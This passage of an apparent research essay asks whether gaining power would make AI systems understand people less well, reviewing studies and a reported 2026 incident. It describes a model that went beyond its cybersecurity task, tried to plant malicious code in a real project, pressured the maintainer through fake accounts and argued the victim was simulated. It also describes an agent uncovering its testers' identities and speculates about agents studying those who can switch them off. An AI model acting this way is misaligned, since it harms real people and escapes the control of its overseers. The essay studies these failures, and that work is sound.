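The scores themselves are harder to explain. The two GPT models scored about 4, which is what we would expect if usage fell on either side of the midpoint at random. The other four scored 6 or more for both speakers, and on the stated definition that goes beyond matching. If the principal is above 2.5% and the teacher is below it, they have swapped styles. For Llama 3.1 70B, this must have happened on an average of at least

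7.1 + 6.4 − 8 = 5.5

of the eight word types. Two people who adapt to each other would normally meet somewhere in the middle. Perhaps the models overdo the adjustment, or perhaps the score does not work quite as described. Either way, a gap of 0.7 reveals little about who was attending to whom.

Other results were closer to the human pattern. In GPT-4.1's conversations, high-status speakers used fewer words like "I" than low-status speakers (1.66% of words against 2.32%) and more words like "we" (3.66% against 2.94%), as human leaders do. Qwen and Phi did not show this. In every model, characters were more persuasive when they had the higher status, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, as judged by GPT-5. Characters also complied with unsafe requests slightly more often when the requester had higher status. But persuasion and compliance depend on how the lower-status character responds, so these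 results concern that character's deference more than the higher-status character's inattention.

None of the measures tested how accurately a model inferred what the other character thought, wanted or felt. For example, a model playing a principal could match a teacher's use of prepositions perfectly without recognizing that the teacher is about to resign.

### Personas and other people's feelings

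Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) came closer to testing empathy in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. They gave four models a persona, such as a white person or a person from Japan, and had them rate from 0 to 100 how strongly someone else had felt an emotion. The 6,050 events came from people's own descriptions, such as feeling sad about job rejections. The researchers varied the race or ethnicity, nationality or religion of the persona and of the person in the story, but kept the event the same.

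The models mostly predicted stronger emotions when the two belonged to the same group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps were 1.73 for race or ethnicity, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they were 0.66, 0.33 and −0.19. These figures aren't comparable to Cohen's d, because Hou and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the average ratings for different pairings of groups. Averages over thousands of events vary much less than individual ratings do, so a gap of 2.40 could mean just a point or two on the 100-point scale.

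The study is relevant to empathy because someone who thinks a stranger is only mildly upset has less reason to be concerned. It does not measure accuracy, since a higher rating can be an overestimate. It also has little to do with power, because a persona's nationality gives it no control over the person in the story, and a manager and her assistant may share a nationality, religion and race. If power works by making people feel distant from others, as Magee and Smith argue, then using "a manager" and "an employee" as personas in the same prompts might produce a similar gap, which would be easy to test.

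Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately Llama 3.1 405B recognized emotions when it was assigned different personas, in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*. The model read 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotions and named the emotion from the persona's standpoint. It was more accurate as a high-income or highly educated person than as a low-income or less educated one. Kraus, Côté and Keltner reported the opposite in humans, with people of higher social class being less accurate.

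We can infer little from this result about how well rich people read emotions. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, so the "right" answer was whatever emotion GPT-4o had to portray. The tested model also had to complete a sentence that began, for example, "As a low-income person, I think", so it may have described how such a person would feel, not how they would read someone else. With a physically disabled persona, it labelled 26.5% of all the emotions as frustration, which looks like a stereotype. The result also concerns income, which is not the same as power.

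### How well do models infer mental states at all?

AI researchers use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer mental states, which covers both perspective-taking and empathic accuracy. They need tests that measure this ability properly before they can ask whether a role reduces it.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic perspective-taking tests for children. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the objections. The tests and their answers were common in the training text, and small changes, such as giving a cupboard transparent doors, sharply reduced the scores. Newer tests use fresh questions. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the best models now perform about as well as people across different tests, but that their success is often fragile. More reasoning does not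 always help, and in one comparison accuracy tended to fall as the models reasoned for longer.

Some of the errors may come from gaps in what models know about the world rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. A review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), describes work that traced many of them to such gaps.

A model can also infer a mental state correctly and then fail to use it. A test might ask whether a shopper knows that the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and then whether she will buy it. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model got 83% of questions about mental states right but only 51% of questions about what the person would do. Reminding the model of the mental state raised the second figure to 62%. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) made models begin their answers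 with a sentence about putting themselves in the character's shoes, and accuracy improved for all five kinds of mental state tested.

If a model scored worse on a test of understanding others when told it was a boss, the role might only have changed how it approached the question, and a different opening sentence in the prompt might restore the score. This resembles the question of whether powerful people are unable or unwilling to understand others.

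Another problem is that some tests are too easy. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) tested whether models let their own knowledge distort their judgement of what someone else believes, the same kind of mistake that the sarcastic e-mail was meant to reveal. People make this mistake, but GPT-5 answered almost perfectly and showed no bias. A boss role could hardly improve on that, and a slight harmful effect might not show up. Researchers need a harder task, in which models still make egocentric mistakes.

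### The closest existing tests

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a task. Pairs of models negotiated over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer, and each model had a private list of how much it valued each issue. The researchers then had models read the fixed transcripts and work out a negotiator's priorities. They knew the right answers because they had written the lists. They could also change one thing about the reader or the negotiator while keeping every offer the same.

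| What the researchers changed | Readers who identified the top priority |
|---|---|
| Reader's own priorities match the negotiator's | 66.6% |
| Reader's own priorities are the inverse | 51.6% |
| Negotiator has a "senior" label | 52.8% |
| Negotiator has a "junior" label | 52.8% |

Guessing would give 20%. A reader who used only the transcript would have given the same answer in both of the first two rows, so the 15-point gap between them shows that the models projected their own priorities onto the negotiator. Even models without any power can therefore make the egocentric mistakes that Galinsky and colleagues attributed to powerful people.

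The seniority labels made no difference to this score, though 320 readings per condition may have been too few to detect a small effect. More importantly, the labels described the person whose mind the model had to read, so the result suggests that models read senior and junior people equally well. The claim about power concerns the rank of the reader, which Li and colleagues did not vary.

*SimpleToM* (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions as various people, including a partner at a law firm and a factory worker, but did not define these roles in relation to anyone else. As the worker, GPT-4o was less than three percentage points worse at inferring mental states and slightly better at predicting behaviour. The worker's description also mentioned distrust of the COVID-19 vaccine, so even this small difference may not be due to rank.

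Other studies give models some actual control inside a game but measure how they behave. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents take money from a shared pool, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a limit. In the most unequal versions, three peasants choose first, then a king sees their choices and can take as much of the rest as it likes. Kings often took so much that the pool collapsed. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, the two models tested behaved almost exactly as before, so the rules seem to have mattered more than the titles.

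Human annotators also read samples of the agents' reasoning and judged whether it was prosocial or self-interested. Borah concludes that subordinates were consistently more prosocial, but OpenAI's o3 reasoned prosocially more often as a boss (83% of samples) than as a worker (68%). The clearest shift towards self-interest came when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. The share of prosocial samples from GPT-4o's kings then fell from 90% to 50%, though each figure is based on only about ten samples.

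A king may take more money because it has more opportunity, so taking more does not show that it understands the peasants less. Kings that could lie did so in 94% of rounds, and most models announced a pool smaller than the real one. Understating the pool benefits the king only if the peasants believe it and hold back, so these kings may have anticipated the peasants' reasoning rather well and cared little about the result.

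Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave some agents managerial authority and measured cooperation and broken promises. Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it, which is again a finding about the subordinate. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied bargaining power, but this changed most models' behavior little, and they tended to concede more when their position was strong. Telling a model that it has more bargaining power evidently does not ensure that it acts that way.

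### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given a model power over someone and then measured how accurately it infers that person's thoughts or feelings. A good starting point would be the frozen negotiations, with a model reading a transcript in one of three positions: it decides whether the negotiator receives a bonus, the negotiator decides whether it receives one, or neither controls the other. The transcript, the reader's own priorities and the amount of work would stay the same. Half of the readers would see neutral names and half would see "manager" and "employee", to separate the effect of control from that of a title.

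The researchers would score how often the reader identifies the negotiator's top priority and whether its wrong guesses lean towards its own priority. They would measure concern separately, for example by letting the reader give the negotiator extra points without losing any itself. They should also instruct some readers to consider the negotiator's point of view. If that closed a gap between the positions, the powerful readers would already have had the ability to take that point of view.

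The prompts should not mention power research, because a model that recognises a power study could act out the published result, as a student might after guessing the purpose of the recall task. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models on a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which everyone else gives the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B went along with the majority 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. Naming the experiment made little difference to two Llama models.

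With 320 readings per condition, a comparison of separate groups would reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600 readings per condition, or fewer if every version used the same transcripts. Readings are easy to collect, but the researchers would also need many new negotiations, because repeated readings of the same negotiation mostly show how the model handles that one.

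If accuracy fell only when the reader was called a manager, the model would most likely be playing a role. A fall under neutral names would be more interesting because it would have to come from having control. Even then, the model would control only points in a game, which is very different from having real power over people.

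## Would an AI understand people less well as it gained power?

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system draw up its nurses' rota, and later also lets it approve leave, set overtime pay and hire temporary staff. The system then has power over the nurses because it controls things they want, not just because a prompt gives it a manager's title. No experiment has yet tested what such a change does to a model, but research on humans suggests possible reasons why power might reduce understanding of other people, and some of them could apply to any decision-maker.

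### Lost ability, unused ability and bad evidence

The system could get worse at understanding the nurses in three ways, which a hospital could tell apart by testing.

| What has gone wrong | How it might happen | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is lost | Later training overwrites it | The system does badly even with good evidence and a direct request to be accurate |
| The ability goes unused | The system fills shifts without considering how nurses will take it | It does well once someone asks |
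| The evidence gets worse | Nurses hide their complaints | Another capable observer with the same evidence makes the same mistakes |

An AI model can't get out of practice at understanding people, as a manager may, while its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stay the same. But its knowledge of people can go out of date, and developers often train models further. Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before. If the hospital's supplier rewarded the system for filled shifts and low costs, but never for judging nurses' feelings correctly, the system might slowly lose that skill. Or it might keep only the part that helps fill shifts cheaply, such as predicting who will agree to an extra shift, and get worse at telling who is exhausted.

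Power could make an AI more likely to understand people poorly, even if nothing inside it resembled a boss's complacency. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to write its staff rota. If the hospital can easily change suppliers, it may do so when the rota keeps upsetting staff, so the supplier has a reason to train the system to understand nurses. If the hospital can no longer run without the system, the supplier has less reason to do this.

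### Which human explanations need a human mind?

The low-dependence explanation applies to any agent that models people in order to get something from them, because the agent has less reason to model them once it can get the same thing elsewhere. If a hospital's AI system can bring in a temporary nurse within the hour, it can keep the ward staffed without knowing why a permanent nurse is unhappy.

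The overload explanation applies less readily to AI. A manager with 30 staff has limited attention and time, whereas a hospital can run 30 copies of a model, each considering a single nurse. But whatever the copies learn still has to reach the copy that makes the decision. AI agents can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks they usually continue from a summary of their earlier work. That summary could omit a nurse's remark about her sick father, much as a busy manager might forget it.

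Social distance seems to depend more on human psychology. Magee and Smith's theory starts from people feeling distant from those they don't need, and it is unclear what the machine equivalent of that feeling would be. A model could imitate the distance of powerful characters in its training text, though the role-play experiments so far show little sign of this. It could also treat people abstractly simply because it has too little detail about them, for example if it receives only monthly averages for each ward.

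Language models do make egocentric mistakes. In one experiment, they projected their own priorities onto negotiators. But the explanation for humans would apply to models only if power made this projection worse, and nobody has shown that it does.

Filtered information is the explanation most likely to apply to an AI, because it depends on what the people under the AI's power do. In an invented example, an AI draws up the rota for 100 nurses, and 30 of them are unhappy with it. While the AI controls only the rota, half of the unhappy nurses complain. The AI receives 15 complaints, and 15 of the 85 nurses who say they are fine (18%) are actually unhappy. Once the AI also controls leave and pay, only one in ten of the unhappy nurses dares to complain. It then receives 3 complaints, and 27 of the 97 nurses who say they are fine (28%) are actually unhappy.

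Thirty percent of the nurses are unhappy, but when one nurse says she is fine, the system now learns almost nothing about whether she is. It could perhaps estimate from resignations and sick leave that about 30 nurses are unhappy, but it still wouldn't know which ones. More computation would not help much, because the evidence is missing. An AI with access to messages and staff records might see more than any human manager could, which would partly make up for what the nurses don't tell it. But nurses who know it reads their messages may start to write them differently too.

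### When is it worth modelling someone?

Low dependence and cheap computation push in opposite directions, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose the system can either follow standard rules or work out how a particular nurse will cope with a run of night shifts. Without this extra work, she is 10 percentage points more likely to go off sick. The system should model her if

p × L > c,

where p is the reduction in the risk (0.1), L is the loss to the system's own objective if she goes off sick, and c is the cost of modelling her. The numbers below are invented and the units arbitrary.

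| Situation | Loss (L) | Expected loss avoided (0.1 × L) | Cost (c) | Model her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system depends on her | 500 | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| It can replace her quickly | 100 | 10 | 20 | No |
| It can replace her quickly, and computation is ten times cheaper | 100 | 10 | 2 | Yes |

Gaining power leads the system to stop modelling her, and cheaper computation leads it to start again. More power could reverse the decision once more. If the system gained so much control over staffing that her leaving meant a loss of only 10, modelling her would avoid an expected loss of 1, which would not justify even the lower cost of computation. An agent will therefore model fewer people if its power grows faster than its computing costs fall, and more people if the reverse is true.

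Real models may never make such a calculation, but training could produce the same pattern if making an effort to understand people improved the system's score in some situations and was wasted in others. That effort also takes more than computation. Asking a nurse how she is takes up her time, and she would need just as much time to answer if chips became ten times cheaper.

The result also depends on whose losses count. So far the system has counted only damage to its own objective. Suppose that going off sick also harms the nurse by 300, and that the system gives her harm half the weight of its own losses. When it can replace her quickly but computation is still expensive, the expected loss avoided becomes

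0.1 × (100 + 0.5 × 300) = 25,

which is more than the cost of 20, so it models her after all. The power to replace a nurse reduces what the system loses when she is ill, but it doesn't reduce what she loses. An agent that cares about people therefore has a reason to understand them that survives its independence from them. This would fit the finding by Côté and colleagues that a prosocial orientation improved accuracy among people who felt powerful.

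### Why understanding might grow with power

The calculation so far concerned one replaceable nurse. Her absence would hardly affect a system that ran the rotas of 40 hospitals, but a strike could harm it a great deal. If a strike meant a loss of 1,000,000 in the same units, and understanding the nurses' grievances cut the risk by one percentage point, that understanding would be worth 10,000. A more powerful agent can have more to lose when people act together, which gives it reason to study whoever can help it, resist it or be persuaded, including union leaders, regulators and the engineers who can switch it off.

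Such an agent would understand some people very well and neglect others, much as the professors in Overbeck and Park's study remembered the facts that were relevant to their decisions. The neglected people would tend to be those with the least leverage, so a test of how well the system understood regulators could lead us to overestimate how well it understood patients.

An agent with more authority would also have more records to read and more conversations to learn from. Agents can already work out a good deal about people from incidental traces. In 2026, engineers at the UK government's AI Security Institute put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite their initial countermeasures, it identified the organisation and a human operator, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did this by piecing together clues, without insight into anyone's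 feelings, but the result suggests that people may find it harder to hide things from a capable agent than from a boss.

Newer and better models will probably get the most authority, so AI's understanding of people could rise along with its power over the years even if power itself somewhat reduced it. To separate the effect of power from the effect of better models, researchers would have to compare how well the same model understands the same people when it has more and less authority over them.

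An AI's predictions could also become more accurate without it understanding people any better, because powerful agents can make people easier to predict by leaving them fewer options. If nurses may swap shifts, work part-time or choose their wards, predicting what each will do takes some knowledge of her life. If they can only accept the rota or resign, the AI can predict "accept" for everyone and usually be right. A fairer test would be to ask the AI what each nurse would choose if she had more options, then check with her somewhere she could answer safely.

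These practical reasons to understand people last only as long as people can affect what happens. An agent that no longer needed human help and that nobody could stop would lose most of those reasons. Whether it kept paying attention to people would then depend largely on whether it cared about them.

### Does understanding bring concern?

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished empathy from sympathy. People predict others partly by putting themselves in their shoes, which he called empathy, and sometimes also feel what they believe the other person feels, which he called sympathy. These are close to what the human research calls perspective-taking and empathic concern. He did not expect the human form of sympathy to arise in an arbitrary AI built to maximise some quantity. Humans use their own brains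 to model others, but a machine could build a separate model of a person and consult it without sharing the person's feelings, just as a chess program can anticipate its opponent's plans without adopting the opponent's goals.

His colleague Rob Bensinger defended a similar distinction against Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine too confused to tell the difference between making people happy and putting them all on a drug drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Loosemore concluded that any AI clever enough to be a threat should understand what its makers meant. Bensinger agreed that it would, but denied that this solves the problem. He compared such an AI to a genie that knows exactly what a wish was supposed to mean and acts on different goals anyway.

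His argument depends on designers having to give a system its goals while it is still fairly simple. Later the system may become clever enough to see that its designers would have wanted different goals, but this knowledge changes its behaviour only if it already has a goal that makes the knowledge matter. Designers could try to build in the instruction "adopt our real values once you understand them", but the early system has to turn that instruction into something it can act on. If it gets this wrong, it will use its later intelligence to pursue the wrong goal.

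Loosemore's side can reply that such a system needs only one goal, to follow people's intended meaning, and that if designers get that goal right, the system can use its understanding to work out the rest. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to instil that goal, which can't be settled by the genie story.

Language models have changed the debate. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked whether MIRI's researchers should now think alignment easier than they had expected, given that GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and keep within moral constraints fairly well. He stressed that he was not claiming they had predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values. Others have made the stronger point that today's models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as intended. It has also become less clear that the original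 argument applies, because in that argument programmers write a goal into a machine before it understands anything, whereas developers of language models first train them on human writing and shape their behaviour afterwards, when the models already understand a lot.

Defenders of the genie argument answer that good behaviour in ordinary conditions may not last once a system is far more capable and pursues its goals much harder, because small errors in those goals would matter more. This is possible, but it is a prediction about future systems, and the behaviour of present ones is at least some evidence. Bensinger's argument seems logically right, since understanding people doesn't guarantee concern for them. But it doesn't show that a model trained to be considerate will lack concern, or something that works like it.

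A different reply is that an AI might develop concern for others as a by-product of learning. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes this argument to dispute it. An agent can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it learns to predict rewards in situations it hasn't met. Suppose it has learned that damage to its own body is bad, and it represents damage to someone else's body in a similar way. It may then predict that the other's injury is bad too, which would give it a crude form of concern that nobody had designed.

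However, further learning could remove this concern for others. Each time the agent predicted a penalty from someone else's injury and none arrived, it would learn from the error to distinguish others' injuries from its own. A better learner would presumably do so sooner, unless its training rewarded it for caring. The argument also has little bearing on language models, which have no body to protect and learn mainly from text.

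### When a model calls an act harmful and does it anyway

A security incident in 2026 provided some unusually direct evidence on the gap between judgement and action. In July, AISI was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off.

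During the attack, the model described the maintainer as simulated. One explanation is that it misunderstood, and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

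After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But these added facts about the victim did not lower the rate at which it attacked. Even with all 16, it continued in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs (12%, approximate 95% confidence interval 4% to 30%). We would expect roughly this result from a system that gives weight to instructions and little to the victim, though the prohibition may also just have been harder to overlook.

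The results could also mean that the model failed to use what it could have worked out. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. This reasoning appears in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, which may not show everything that influenced it. A model that answers a separate question about harm well can judge harm, but it may still never consider the victim during the task, just as a manager may be able to describe her staff's worries when asked but not think of them while cutting the budget.

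Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

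If this explanation is right, the model still had its understanding of people and was using it, but its goal had distorted its beliefs about another person. This could also happen to a powerful agent, and perhaps more often, because an agent that can do more to people has more occasions when it would be convenient to believe that they don't mind or aren't real.

Six of the seven models in the replay showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, they found clear evidence of it in just three models. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 to 60% for Mythos 5, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 32%.

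Such a wide range suggests that capability does not make the behaviour inevitable. But the newer Claude models, which attacked much less than Mythos 5, also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models took to be real. The simulations could also have exaggerated the problem, since a model that thinks its victim is imaginary has less reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra usually said the results it saw were fabricated.

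None of these experiments varied how much power the models had, so they can't show that power widens the gap. They do show that an interview is a poor test of whether a model will act on its understanding of people. A useful next experiment would be to ask the model about harm during the task, just before it acts. If the attacks then stopped, the model had probably not been using a judgement it could make. If it answered that a real person would suffer and attacked anyway, better understanding would not have protected the victim.
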